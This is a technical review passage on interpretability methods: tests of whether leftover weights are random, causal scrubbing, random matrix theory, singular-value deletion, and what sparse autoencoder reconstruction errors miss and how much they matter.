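The independence estimate relies on the assumption that the leftover weights are random. Researchers can test this assumption by replacing the leftovers with random numbers and comparing the result with the real network. Gross and colleagues did so for the four noisy matrices that contribute to the attention scores in their four-number model.

### Shuffling the leftover weights

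The entries of each leftover matrix are close to normally distributed, so a histogram shows no sign of a pattern. But a histogram does not show where in the matrix the entries are. To test their arrangement, Gross and colleagues replaced the entries with random ones and multiplied the four matrices together, repeating this 100 times. In one version they effectively shuffled each matrix's own entries, and in another they drew new entries from a normal distribution.

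The largest difference within a row of the product averaged 1.31 both for the shuffled entries (standard deviation 0.13) and for the new ones (0.14). In the trained network it is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. A hundred trials are too few to estimate how often chance would produce such a value, but it is clearly unusual.

The excess also has a visible pattern. Errors in both directions tend to be larger when the attending number and the attended number are large. Gross and colleagues suggest that training left larger errors there because they do less harm. If the largest number in a list is 60, the next largest is about 15 lower on average, so a small error in the attention scores rarely changes the answer. If the largest is 12, the average gap is only 3.

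The leftover matrices are not quite structureless, since part of their pattern can be described in a sentence. The pattern matters little in practice, because the excess over the random value amounts to less than a tenth of a step between neighbouring numbers. It may be absent from some of the other models. Random entries should give a difference of about 1.3 for nearly every model, because the norms of the leftovers hardly vary, but the actual difference varies widely.

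Gross has also described what he called very preliminary evidence from other small networks, mostly ones trained on modular addition. As the explanation got cruder and the proof shorter, the results with a randomised remainder fell steeply, much as the proven bounds did. He concluded that only a narrow band of hypotheses leaves a remainder that is structureless but that nobody can prove harmless. If that holds up, estimating the remainder would rarely do much that a proof could not. The attention leftovers of the four-number model fall inside this band because they do almost no damage but badly weaken the shortest proofs.

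### Swapping activations between inputs

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a similar test for activations, where the random replacements come from other inputs. The method starts from a precise hypothesis about which parts of a network matter and what each represents. Suppose a network takes three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis might be that unit A records whether the first number is above 3, unit B does the same for the second, and a later unit combines the two, while the third number and a unit C play no part.

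If the researchers are right, two kinds of replacement should not hurt the network's performance. On the input 5, 6, 7, they can replace A's activation with the one it has on 8, 0, 4, because 8 is also above 3. They can replace C's activation with the one it has on any input. Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes every replacement the hypothesis permits, working back from the output and choosing the other inputs at random. The researchers then measure how much worse the network does.

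Redwood Research prefers to replace C with its value from another input rather than set it to zero, because C may matter in ways that have nothing to do with the input. For example, later layers might rely on its usual size. The replacement keeps the usual range of sizes and removes only the connection with the current input.

The researchers tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. On their scale, 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is what it would score with the correct answers shuffled. A hypothesis that specified which three attention heads carry the information and how two of them work recovered 88%. Giving details of the third head instead recovered 84%, and including all the details recovered 72%. The more the researchers specified, the more they could replace, and the replacements revealed information that their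 explanation had missed or misdescribed.

They also tested the standard account of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts B. In a language model with two attention layers, this account recovered only 35% of performance on text where induction is likely to help. They then revised the account by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, letting it use more of the first layer's output, and treating three first-layer heads as a special case. The revised account recovered 86%.

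A remainder can pass this test and still matter. Suppose two unexplained terms are each +1 or −1 and always have the same sign in the real network. Their sum is then +2 or −2, so its average square is 4. Drawing the two terms from different inputs makes their signs independent, and the average square falls to 2. If the sum is harmful interference, the scrubbed network does better than the real one, and the hypothesis looks more accurate than it is. The shuffling test on the four-number model had the same bias, because the random leftovers gave smaller errors than the real ones.

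Redwood Research describes another case, in which a network uses a rule of thumb and has other parts that suppress it where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the suppressing parts only hurt performance, so leaving them out of the explanation can inflate its score. Redwood suggests letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis wherever the detail would change the result most. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

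A few months after publication, one of the test's developers wrote in a comment that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret its percentages. Scores in the range the team was getting could mean that an explanation was nearly complete or that it was useless. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, later wrote that the low scores had led the team to abandon interpretability research, and that he doubted anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. Explanations of toy networks did better, and another commenter, who had written a separate version of the test, reported that the Fourier explanation of modular addition held up quite well.

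*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaces the single percentage with statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on that circuit alone, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary.

### The singular values of a random matrix

Causal scrubbing needs a hypothesis and a set of inputs. Random matrix theory, which physicists developed to study heavy atomic nuclei, needs only the weights. If the entries of a large matrix are independent, average zero and have standard deviation σ, its singular values follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n is at least m, they nearly all lie between

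σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m)

A singular value above the upper limit is a sign of a pattern that random entries would almost never produce.

The four leftover matrices can be compared with the law using the norms that Gross and colleagues report, though they do not make this comparison themselves. On average, each outer leftover has a Frobenius norm of about 9.9 spread over 64 × 32 = 2,048 entries, so a typical entry has size 0.22. The law then gives an upper limit of 0.22 × (8 + 5.66), or about 3.0, for the singular values. The largest singular value averages 3.8, about a quarter above that limit, whereas chance would move the largest value of a random matrix this size by only several per cent.

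Q and K behave differently. Their remainders have a norm of about 4.4 over 32 × 32 entries, which gives a typical entry of 0.14 and an upper limit of about 1.6. The measured average is 1.5, as expected for noise.

The outer matrices therefore still contain a pattern that is not visible in their histograms. This is probably because the copying half of the attention head reads the same token activations and has to distinguish 64 numbers. If so, the leftovers are noise from another circuit, in Gross's sense, rather than noise that does nothing.

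*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) applies this theory to image classifiers. Its main example is a network with three hidden layers of 512 units that sorts small images into ten classes. Before training, the singular values of the network's weight matrices follow the law, as expected. After training, most still follow a slightly adjusted version, and a few larger ones fall outside it.

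The adjustment weakens this evidence, because the researchers fitted the upper limit and the spread to the trained matrix instead of calculating them in advance. They therefore ran other tests that do not depend on the overall shape. One concerns the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix, singular values rarely come very close to each other. After rescaling so that the average gap is 1, the probability of a gap smaller than s is

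1 − exp(−πs²/4)

Under the random prediction, a gap below 0.1 occurs about 0.8% of the time, compared with about 9.5% if the values were scattered independently along a line. Thamm and colleagues tested networks including AlexNet and two versions of VGG, which are large image classifiers, and could not distinguish the gaps in any of them from the random prediction.

The entries of a random direction follow a normal distribution. Most of the directions that go with the trained matrix's singular values passed a test for this, and only those with the largest singular values failed. In these networks, training appears to have added a few strong patterns to the random initial weights.

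Transformers fit this pattern less closely. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined BERT, Pythia and Llama language models and found singular values both above and below the range expected of a random matrix. The matrices that attention heads use to compare and read tokens have many unusually large singular values. The MLP matrices in BERT and Pythia also have unusually small ones. The matrices that write an attention head's result back to the residual stream were the closest to random.

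Training can produce unusually small singular values as well as large ones. An MLP in a transformer typically expands its input fourfold, so n is 4m and the limits for a random matrix are σ√m and 3σ√m. If training pushes a singular value well below σ√m, the layer responds less to that direction than a random layer would. In a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so a small singular value is not evidence of training.

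To check that these directions matter, Staats and colleagues compared them with the directions along which the layer's input activations vary. In one BERT layer, directions both above and below the random range had overlaps greater than 0.5 with the activation directions. If the two sets were unrelated, the largest overlap in this 768-dimensional space would be a little over 0.1.

### Deleting the weak singular values

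A more direct test is to remove part of a matrix and run the network. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix in a Pythia model by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured the change in perplexity on text from books. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

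Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage in every type of matrix. In the MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting groups from the middle, even though it changed the weights less. The smallest singular values matter more than the middle ones because the activations vary strongly along their directions.

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, got nearly the opposite result. They replaced a single matrix in a language model with a low-rank approximation, a method they call LASER. They mainly tested it on GPT-J, which has six billion weights, with factual questions such as what the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux is.

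Sharma and colleagues could discard most of the pieces of the attention matrices without much effect. Discarding pieces of the MLP matrices made the answers worse in the early layers but better from about the twentieth layer on. The best single reduction raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0% with no further training. They repeated the search with three models on eight tasks, choosing each reduction on a fifth of the questions and testing it on the rest. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations, stayed the same in one, and fell by 0.1 points in the other. But in six of the 24, the model's probabilities for the right answers got worse on average.

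When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak pieces of a matrix, GPT-J tended to answer either with common words such as "the" and "of" or with a wrong answer of the right type, so the weak pieces were not noise. The unmodified model often answered the same questions with common words. The researchers suspect that the strong and weak pieces lead to different answers, and that the model produces a generic word when they conflict. Removing the weak pieces mostly recovered facts that appear rarely in the training data.

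However, GPT-J's perplexity on its training text rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after a reduction in an MLP input matrix, and to 4.9 after one in an output matrix. The weak pieces therefore helped the model a little on ordinary text, although they made it worse at factual questions.

### Why the results differ

Staats and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing. They fine-tuned BERT, training the finished model further on a set of yes-or-no questions. When they deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the variation between five training runs, but when they deleted the same tenth afterwards, accuracy fell sharply. They argue that this explains why an earlier compression study by Hsu and colleagues, which fine-tuned first, found small singular values essential, while Sharma and colleagues, who did no fine-tuning, found gains from removing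 them.

| What the researchers deleted | Network | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest tenth, in all MLP matrices of one type | Pythia, no fine-tuning | Worse text prediction than after deleting some middle tenths |
| Smallest tenth, before fine-tuning | BERT | No clear change in final accuracy |
| Smallest tenth, after fine-tuning | BERT | Sharp fall in accuracy |
| Weak pieces of one late MLP matrix | GPT-J, no fine-tuning | Facts: 13.1% to 24.0%; perplexity: 4.8 to 5.0 |

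Timing is probably not the whole explanation, because Staats and colleagues found that the smallest singular values matter in Pythia, which had not been fine-tuned. The studies also measured different things. Both found that deletion makes prediction worse on ordinary text. Sharma and colleagues found gains on particular question sets, after searching for the layer and amount of reduction that worked best for each one. Staats and colleagues deleted a fixed share of the singular values from every layer, including the early layers where Sharma and colleagues also saw harm.

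Some small singular values don't look random. The ones that Staats and colleagues found important lie below the random range, so a test based on random matrix theory would have detected them. LASER keeps only the strongest components, so it can remove both the random-looking middle values and the learned values below them. This kind of experiment can't show whether the random-looking part alone is dispensable.

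Staats and colleagues also warn that compressing a model after alignment training could erase the alignment. Their evidence comes from the yes-or-no task in BERT, so the warning remains a conjecture for the models that companies deploy.

### Patterns that pass the tests

The published abstract of *Small Singular Values Matter* treats agreement with random matrix theory as evidence of randomness. Thamm and colleagues had already described a case where this inference fails. Suppose a network with random weights labels a set of examples, and a second network of the same design learns to imitate it perfectly. If the second network ends up with the same weights, they will pass every test in random matrix theory because the first network's weights were random, even though they contain everything the second network learned. Thamm and colleagues think that comparing weights with random matrix theory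 works well on image classifiers because the rule such a network learns fits into a few strong patterns.

Each test can rule out only the patterns that would change what it measures. A histogram detects unusual values but not their arrangement. Shuffling detects an arrangement only if it changes the largest row difference, and comparison with the Marchenko–Pastur law detects directions that are too strong or too weak for a random matrix. The digits of π pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, although a short program can generate them. No general method can find the shortest description of an arbitrary list of numbers, so no collection of tests can establish that a remainder has no description shorter than itself.

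Weights can also be random and still be necessary for a network's performance. Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers with four hidden layers. In one, they froze the first two weight matrices at their random starting values, so only the later layers could learn. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for the fully trained classifier. They then removed singular values from the first two matrices of each network until 80% of the total was gone. The fully trained network still got 50% right, but the accuracy of the one with frozen matrices fell to chance.

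The frozen matrices contained no learned pattern and would have passed any fair test of randomness, but the later layers had learned to work with those particular numbers. Replacing them with new random draws would presumably have been just as damaging, so calling a remainder random does not by itself justify swapping it for other random values.

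## What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct, and whether it matters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a network's activations imperfectly, and each token of text gives a new sample of the error. Researchers can check whether these errors follow a rule. They can also replace the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see what changes.

### The formula and the error

In symbols, an SAE turns an activation vector x into a longer list z and a copy x̂:

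z = σ(Ux + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

U and D are the two matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and σ is the ReLU or a similar function. Each column of D is one dictionary direction, with its strength in z. Training adjusts all four to minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + a penalty for non-zero entries in z

The error is e = x − x̂, and the first term of the loss is its squared length. The width W of an SAE is the number of directions in its dictionary, and L0 is the average number of directions it uses per token. Some designs drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

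The usual measure of the remainder is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It is the average squared length of e divided by the variance of the activations, which is their average squared distance from their mean.

Suppose an SAE that has learned only the horizontal directions is given four activations: (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), and each has a squared distance of 17 from it, so the variance is 17. The SAE reconstructs (4, 1) as (4, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 1) with squared length 1. The other three errors have the same length, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 1/17, or about 6%. The FVU does not depend on how the network uses the activations. If the next layer reads only the second coordinate, the SAE has lost everything that layer uses.

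SAEs for large models leave much more than 6% of the variance unexplained. Shi and colleagues report that three SAEs for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million directions, each explained at least 65% of the variance, so their FVU could be as high as 0.35.

### Predicting the error from the activation

In the invented example, the error is the second coordinate of the activation, so a matrix that keeps this coordinate and sets the other to zero predicts it perfectly. But a linear prediction can fail even when the error depends entirely on the activation. Suppose the activation x is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and the error is x². The best-fitting straight line for the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) is flat, so it predicts none of the variation in the error.

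In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) fitted linear predictions of this kind to the errors of 329 published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted each prediction on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. They scored predictions by R², the share of the variation a prediction accounts for.

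For the error vector, R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 depending on the SAE, which the researchers summarise as about half. Wider SAEs and those with a higher L0 had less predictable errors. Shi and colleagues point out that this R² is an average over the vector's coordinates, which gives a coordinate that hardly varies the same weight as one that varies a lot. It is therefore not exactly the share of the error's total variance that can be predicted.

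The length of the error was easier to predict. A weighted sum of the activation's entries predicted the squared length with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95 in most cases, though R² was lower in the first and last few layers. The abstract's figure of over 90% is at the upper end of this range. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, did much worse except in the first few layers.

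Engels and colleagues explain why missing features would make the length of the error predictable. Suppose the error consists of two features at right angles, each either absent or present at a fixed strength, 2 for one and 3 for the other. The squared length of the error is 4 if only the first is present, 9 if only the second is, and 13 if both are. Twice the first coordinate plus three times the second gives the same number in each case. With many features that are nearly at right angles and seldom occur together, a weighted sum like this should still match the squared length well.

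Shrinkage alone does not explain the predicted errors. SAEs tend to make their reconstructions too short, by about 10% in the Gemma collection, and if that were the only problem, the errors would point along the activation. But the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, where 1 means the same direction.

Larger SAEs also mostly have their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by one constant gives a good estimate of a larger SAE's error on that token.

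### How the error shrinks as the dictionary grows

For layer 20 of the Gemma model with nine billion weights, and SAEs that use about 60 directions per token, Engels and colleagues fitted the curve

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

For a dictionary of W = 131,072 directions, the curve gives a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.186 + 2.708/W^0.317, or about 0.25. The curve never falls below 0.186, however large W becomes.

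The researchers then added the linear prediction of the error to the SAE's reconstruction. The remaining error, which they call nonlinear error, was about 0.122 of the variance at every width. The two fits divide the error into three parts. Error from absent features shrinks as the dictionary grows, linear error is predictable from the activation but never disappears, and nonlinear error is the rest. The table shows the size of each part, calculated from the fitted formulas.

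| Directions in the dictionary | Absent features | Linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 |

Halving the absent part of the error takes about nine times as many directions. At 131,072 directions, the two predictable parts make up 51% of the error, which agrees with the summary figure of about half.

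The last row is an extrapolation that assumes the nonlinear part stays constant beyond the widths anyone measured. In some other layers, that part fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew, although few SAEs were available there. Shi and colleagues stress that a constant in a fitted curve doesn't prove that no method could do better.

The error levels off outside this one layer too. Gao and colleagues (2024) had already needed a constant term to fit the errors of SAEs they trained on GPT-4. They suggested that activations might contain a component with no sparse structure, such as random noise. A sparse dictionary reconstructs noise poorly, because noise doesn't consist of a few strong directions at a time. As a check, they trained SAEs on random data with the same number of dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell roughly as W^(−0.04) on the random data, against W^(−0.26) on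 the real activations. By those exponents, doubling the dictionary removes about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on the activations of GPT-2 small. So noise would produce a nearly flat curve, but other causes could produce one too.

### What the nonlinear part could be

Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component, which could be noise or anything else that doesn't fit into a few directions. An SAE's error then has three sources:

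e = features missing from the dictionary + the dense component + error that the SAE introduces

The introduced error comes from the SAE using slightly wrong directions or strengths for the features it has. They interpret the linearly predictable part as mostly missing features and the dense component, and the nonlinear part as mostly introduced error. If they are right, close to half of the dark matter in a wide SAE comes from the SAE itself rather than the network.

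To test this on activations with known contents, they passed an SAE's own reconstructions, which are sums of known dictionary directions, through the SAE in place of real activations. They deleted directions from the dictionary to imitate missing features, added random noise to the input to imitate the dense component, and added random noise to the output to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. When they built the test activations from random directions instead, the method gave wrong estimates even without added noise. The method therefore depends on real features being arranged much like the directions an SAE learns, which nobody can check directly.

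The linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ somewhat, and the length of the nonlinear part is harder to predict. New SAEs trained on each part had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.54 on the linear part and 0.59 on the nonlinear part, and the directions learned from the nonlinear part scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These gaps are small, and an FVU of 0.54 is poor. If the linear part consists largely of features the original SAE missed, a new SAE should have found more of them.

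Introduced error could come from the SAE's encoder, which computes the strengths in z with only one matrix multiplication and one simple function. Engels and colleagues instead chose the strengths with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches step by step for a better combination of the same dictionary directions. They kept the number of directions per token the same as the SAE's. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed. A weak encoder is therefore not the main cause of introduced error, though errors in the dictionary itself could be.

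SAE outputs for earlier parts of the network predicted slightly more of the error at layer 20. That layer's residual stream is made up of the previous layer's stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The SAE output for each of these predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the whole error. The layer-20 SAE's own output predicted 50% of its nonlinear error, but this is partly because the definition of the error includes that output.

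Alternatively, the network may have features that no single direction can represent. Shi and colleagues describe a language model that represents character counts along a curve in its activations, and others that represent the days of the week as a circle. An SAE can approximate a curve with many short straight pieces, and a closer fit takes more pieces. Curved features alone would not force the error to level off above zero, since a larger dictionary can always add pieces.

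*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on clinical text and compared them with general-purpose ones. The specialised SAEs left smaller errors, and a smaller share of that error was linearly predictable. This is what one would expect if much of the linear error consists of features that a general dictionary has no room for. Specialisation did not eliminate the nonlinear error, and its source is still unknown.

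### Putting the copy back into the network

A direct way to test whether SAE errors matter is to replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction of it and let the network continue. The change in the output is hard to judge without a comparison, because any other change of the same size to the activation might affect the output as much.

*SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) compares SAE reconstructions of activations in GPT-2 small, an early language model, with random points at the same distance from the true activations. It uses about two million tokens of text and measures the change in the predicted probabilities of the next token by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with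 a random point, depending on the layer. For the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Replacing the activation of one token instead of all of them left the ratio above 2, so the gap doesn't come from errors accumulating across a text. Shrinkage did not explain it either. When Gurnee compared individual copies with 500 random points each, many copies did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many others did far more. The tokens with the largest gaps had nothing obvious in common, but they tended to be the same tokens at different layers.

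This seemed to count against SAEs, since their errors fell where the network is most sensitive. A comment on the post suggested a more favorable interpretation. If an SAE finds the right directions but gets their strengths slightly wrong, its errors lie along directions the network uses, so a small error there should do more damage than a random one of the same size.

The comparison was also unfair because a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions spreads a change evenly over all of them, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the original gap and then tried better baselines. They shifted the activation along the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with the same means and covariances as the real ones. At layer 6, these shifts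 did about as much damage as the SAE errors. The match was looser at other layers, and they say this variation still needs an explanation.

An earlier attempt at a matched baseline moved the activation towards another activation. Moving it this way also subtracts part of the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction accounts for much of the damage.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by shifting GPT-2's activations. Small shifts hardly change the output, but at some distance it changes abruptly. Shifts towards SAE copies had almost the same effect as shifts towards real activations, though the abrupt change came slightly later. This suggests that the copies have lost a little information but otherwise resemble real activations.

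SAE errors are harmful, though not unusually so compared with the better baselines. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a mixture of features, so an SAE error does roughly as much damage as mixing in features from unrelated text. In a related test, Engels and colleagues added back one part of the error at a time. Each part restored the network's performance roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part affects the output even if the SAE introduced it.

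### Large errors that do nothing and small ones that matter

SAE training penalizes all errors of the same length equally, even though they can affect the network's predictions by different amounts. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) made random changes to the outputs of MLP layers and found only a weak correlation between the size of a change and its effect on the model's loss (the model's average prediction error).

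Braun and colleagues (2024), whose study Shi and colleagues review, found that an ordinary SAE trained on GPT-2 small used 593 of its directions for the neighbourhood of one direction along which the activations vary strongly. Replacing that direction's value with its value from other inputs barely changed the output, except at the first token. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs end to end, to preserve the network's output and not just the activation. One of these SAEs used two directions for the same neighbourhood.

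The opposite case may be more worrying. For each word in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculated the direction in the activations that most raises the model's chance of producing that word, immediately or later. They then separated out the part of a concept's vector that a sparse combination of these directions could describe. With 16 directions, this part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of a second concept's vector put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining 93% or so did this in 5%. Shi and colleagues, who describe the experiment, note that the model is proprietary and that they found no replication.

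Together, the two experiments show that FVU is a poor measure of how much an SAE's error matters, although neither experiment measured an SAE's error. An SAE with an FVU of 0.07 could in principle miss the part of an activation that determines the answer.

### Why "loss recovered" flatters an SAE

Many papers report a behavioural score called loss recovered. It compares the model's loss with the SAE's copy in place to its normal loss and to its loss after an ablation:

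loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the copy) / (ablated loss − normal loss)

Suppose a model's normal loss is 3.0, its loss with the SAE's reconstruction is 3.4, and setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 11.0. The loss recovered is 7.6/8.0, or 95%. Zeroing the residual stream wipes out everything that earlier layers computed, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. If the activation is replaced with its average instead and the loss rises only to 7.0, the same SAE scores 90%. Shi and colleagues warn that published scores use both kinds of ablation and that readers cannot compare them directly.

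Researchers can instead convert the lost performance into training compute, because language models improve fairly predictably with more of it. In the invented example, suppose that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.4. The copy raised the loss by 0.4, so the model now performs like one trained with a tenth of the compute. The SAE described as "95% recovered" has therefore lost the equivalent of 90% of the training compute. This conversion also has a weakness, because a model with an SAE in it may fail at different things from a smaller model with the same average loss.

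Both measures use the loss, which depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Gurnee points out that the copy could leave this probability unchanged while altering all the others. Loss recovered would then be perfect even though the model's predictions had changed, but the KL divergence would be above zero.

Scores for one layer also don't predict what happens when SAEs replace several layers at once. *ReSAE* (2026) removes the part of a layer's activation that a linear formula can predict from an earlier layer, and trains the SAE on the rest. In tests on Pythia, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones, but the model's loss was lower with them when SAEs replaced several layers together. Choosing the SAEs with the smaller FVU would have meant choosing the worse ones for explaining the model across layers.

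### Errors inside circuits

A circuit made of SAE features is supposed to show how a network gets from its input to its answer. Marks and colleagues (2025) built such circuits with two kinds of node, the SAE's features at each layer and its reconstruction error at that layer. One task was subject-verb agreement, in which the model should continue "The girls that the assistants hate" with "go" rather than "goes".

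*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study, repeated this work on a Gemma model with two billion weights. Replacing the errors in the residual stream with their averages destroyed performance, as it had for Marks and colleagues. Doing the same for MLP and attention layers did much less harm. One likely reason is that the residual stream contains everything earlier layers have written, so an error there affects all of it.

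The most influential error in the published circuit was at layer 17, and it fed directly into a layer 18 feature for plural subjects. After layer 18, the influence of the errors fell sharply. Restoring the normal values of a small group of features in the middle to late layers completely undid the damage.

They suggest that the network builds up some features over several layers. An SAE trained on one of those layers would have only a half-finished version of such a feature, and might leave it in the error. They planned to test this with a crosscoder, which describes many layers at once, but did not. A less interesting possibility is that the errors just keep activations within their normal range, and that later layers malfunction without them.

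Putting the error from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject pushes the model towards the plural verb, so the errors contain information about the particular sentence. This seems to favour the first account, but it would also happen if the SAE had found the "plural" direction and recorded it at 90% of its true strength. The missing 10% would be in the error and would still push the model towards the plural verb.

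The study also shows a problem with how researchers score circuits. The standard score, faithfulness, is a ratio like loss recovered, and its denominator is close to zero when the full model is unsure of the answer. A few extreme values can then dominate the average. When the researchers kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences on which the model was confident, the score of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the others.

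### Error nodes in Anthropic's circuit tracing

In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing an activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later layers. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a model whose steps are easier to follow.

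This replacement model makes errors, so for each prompt the researchers calculate the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output and add it back as a fixed value, called an error node. With the error nodes added and the attention patterns held at their original values, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt. Because this match is guaranteed, it is not evidence that the features explain the output.

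The useful evidence is how much of the influence passes through error nodes. Shi and colleagues report the figures for an 18-layer model and a transcoder with ten million features. Ameisen and colleagues weight every path from the input tokens to the output by its strength, then add up the share of influence that avoids error nodes. This share was 0.61, but only 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer and the same total number of features.

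Most of that improvement seems to come from shorter paths. Average path length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, while the share of influence at single steps that comes from features rather than errors rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. If each step avoids error nodes with these probabilities, independently of the others, a path avoids them altogether with probability 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 in the older design and 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 in the newer one, both close to the measured values. With the older design's 0.78 per step and the newer design's 2.3 steps, the result would be about 0.56, so the shorter paths alone would produce most of the increase. This rough calculation suggests that the cross-layer transcoder mainly reduces the number of places where an error can enter.

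In the companion case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers judged that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues caution against comparing this figure with the 39% or with an FVU. The quarter counts prompts, the 39% weighs paths, and an FVU measures the size of vectors, and no known formula converts one into another.

### Looking for information with probes

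Researchers can also look for lost information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as whether a text is in French. If a probe does better on the original activations than on an SAE's features, the SAE may have lost information about that property.

Board games provide a clean test because the true state of the board is known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on the move lists of chess games, then trained SAEs on its activations. Shi and colleagues report that ordinary probes detected properties of the board with a score of 0.98, while the best individual SAE features scored 0.48. Combining the features that precisely indicated a property rebuilt the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for probes. SAEs trained on an untrained transformer scored 0.11 and 0.01 on these two tests, so the original SAEs had recovered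 real knowledge of the board, but less than the activations contained.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE features with logistic regression on raw language model activations. They chose conditions in which a ready-made list of concepts ought to help, such as few training examples, wrong labels, rare categories, and test data unlike the training data. The SAE probes did better on some datasets but worse on average in every condition. Adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not reliably improve results.

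These comparisons do not show whether the lost performance comes from information left in the SAE's error or from information spread over many features. A direct test would train probes on the error. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* tried this, on the theory that errors contain features derived from combinations of simpler ones, and got inconclusive results. A positive result would also have been hard to interpret, because a probe could detect something in the error that the dictionary already has a direction for. For example, if an SAE records "French" too weakly, some of it remains in the error.

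### When the error is small and the explanation is wrong

FVU counts everything an SAE reproduces as explained, so it can also make the remainder look too small. Shi and colleagues describe a simple example from Chanin and colleagues (2025). Suppose one feature is "starts with S" and another is "is the word *short*", so the second never occurs without the first. Their directions, w₁ and w₂, are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when present.

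A correct dictionary contains w₁, labelled "starts with S", and w₂, and uses both for the word "short", at a total strength of 2. Another dictionary contains w₁ and the combined direction w₁ + w₂, and uses only the combined direction for "short", at a strength of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so both have an FVU of zero. But a training penalty on total strength is lower for the second, even though its "starts with S" entry is inactive on a word that starts with S.

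Chanin and colleagues found an SAE feature in a Gemma model with two billion weights that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short". A separate feature for "short" was active on that word, and setting it to zero lowered the score of the correct letter, relative to the wrong ones, by more than 6 points. Every other feature had an effect below 0.5.

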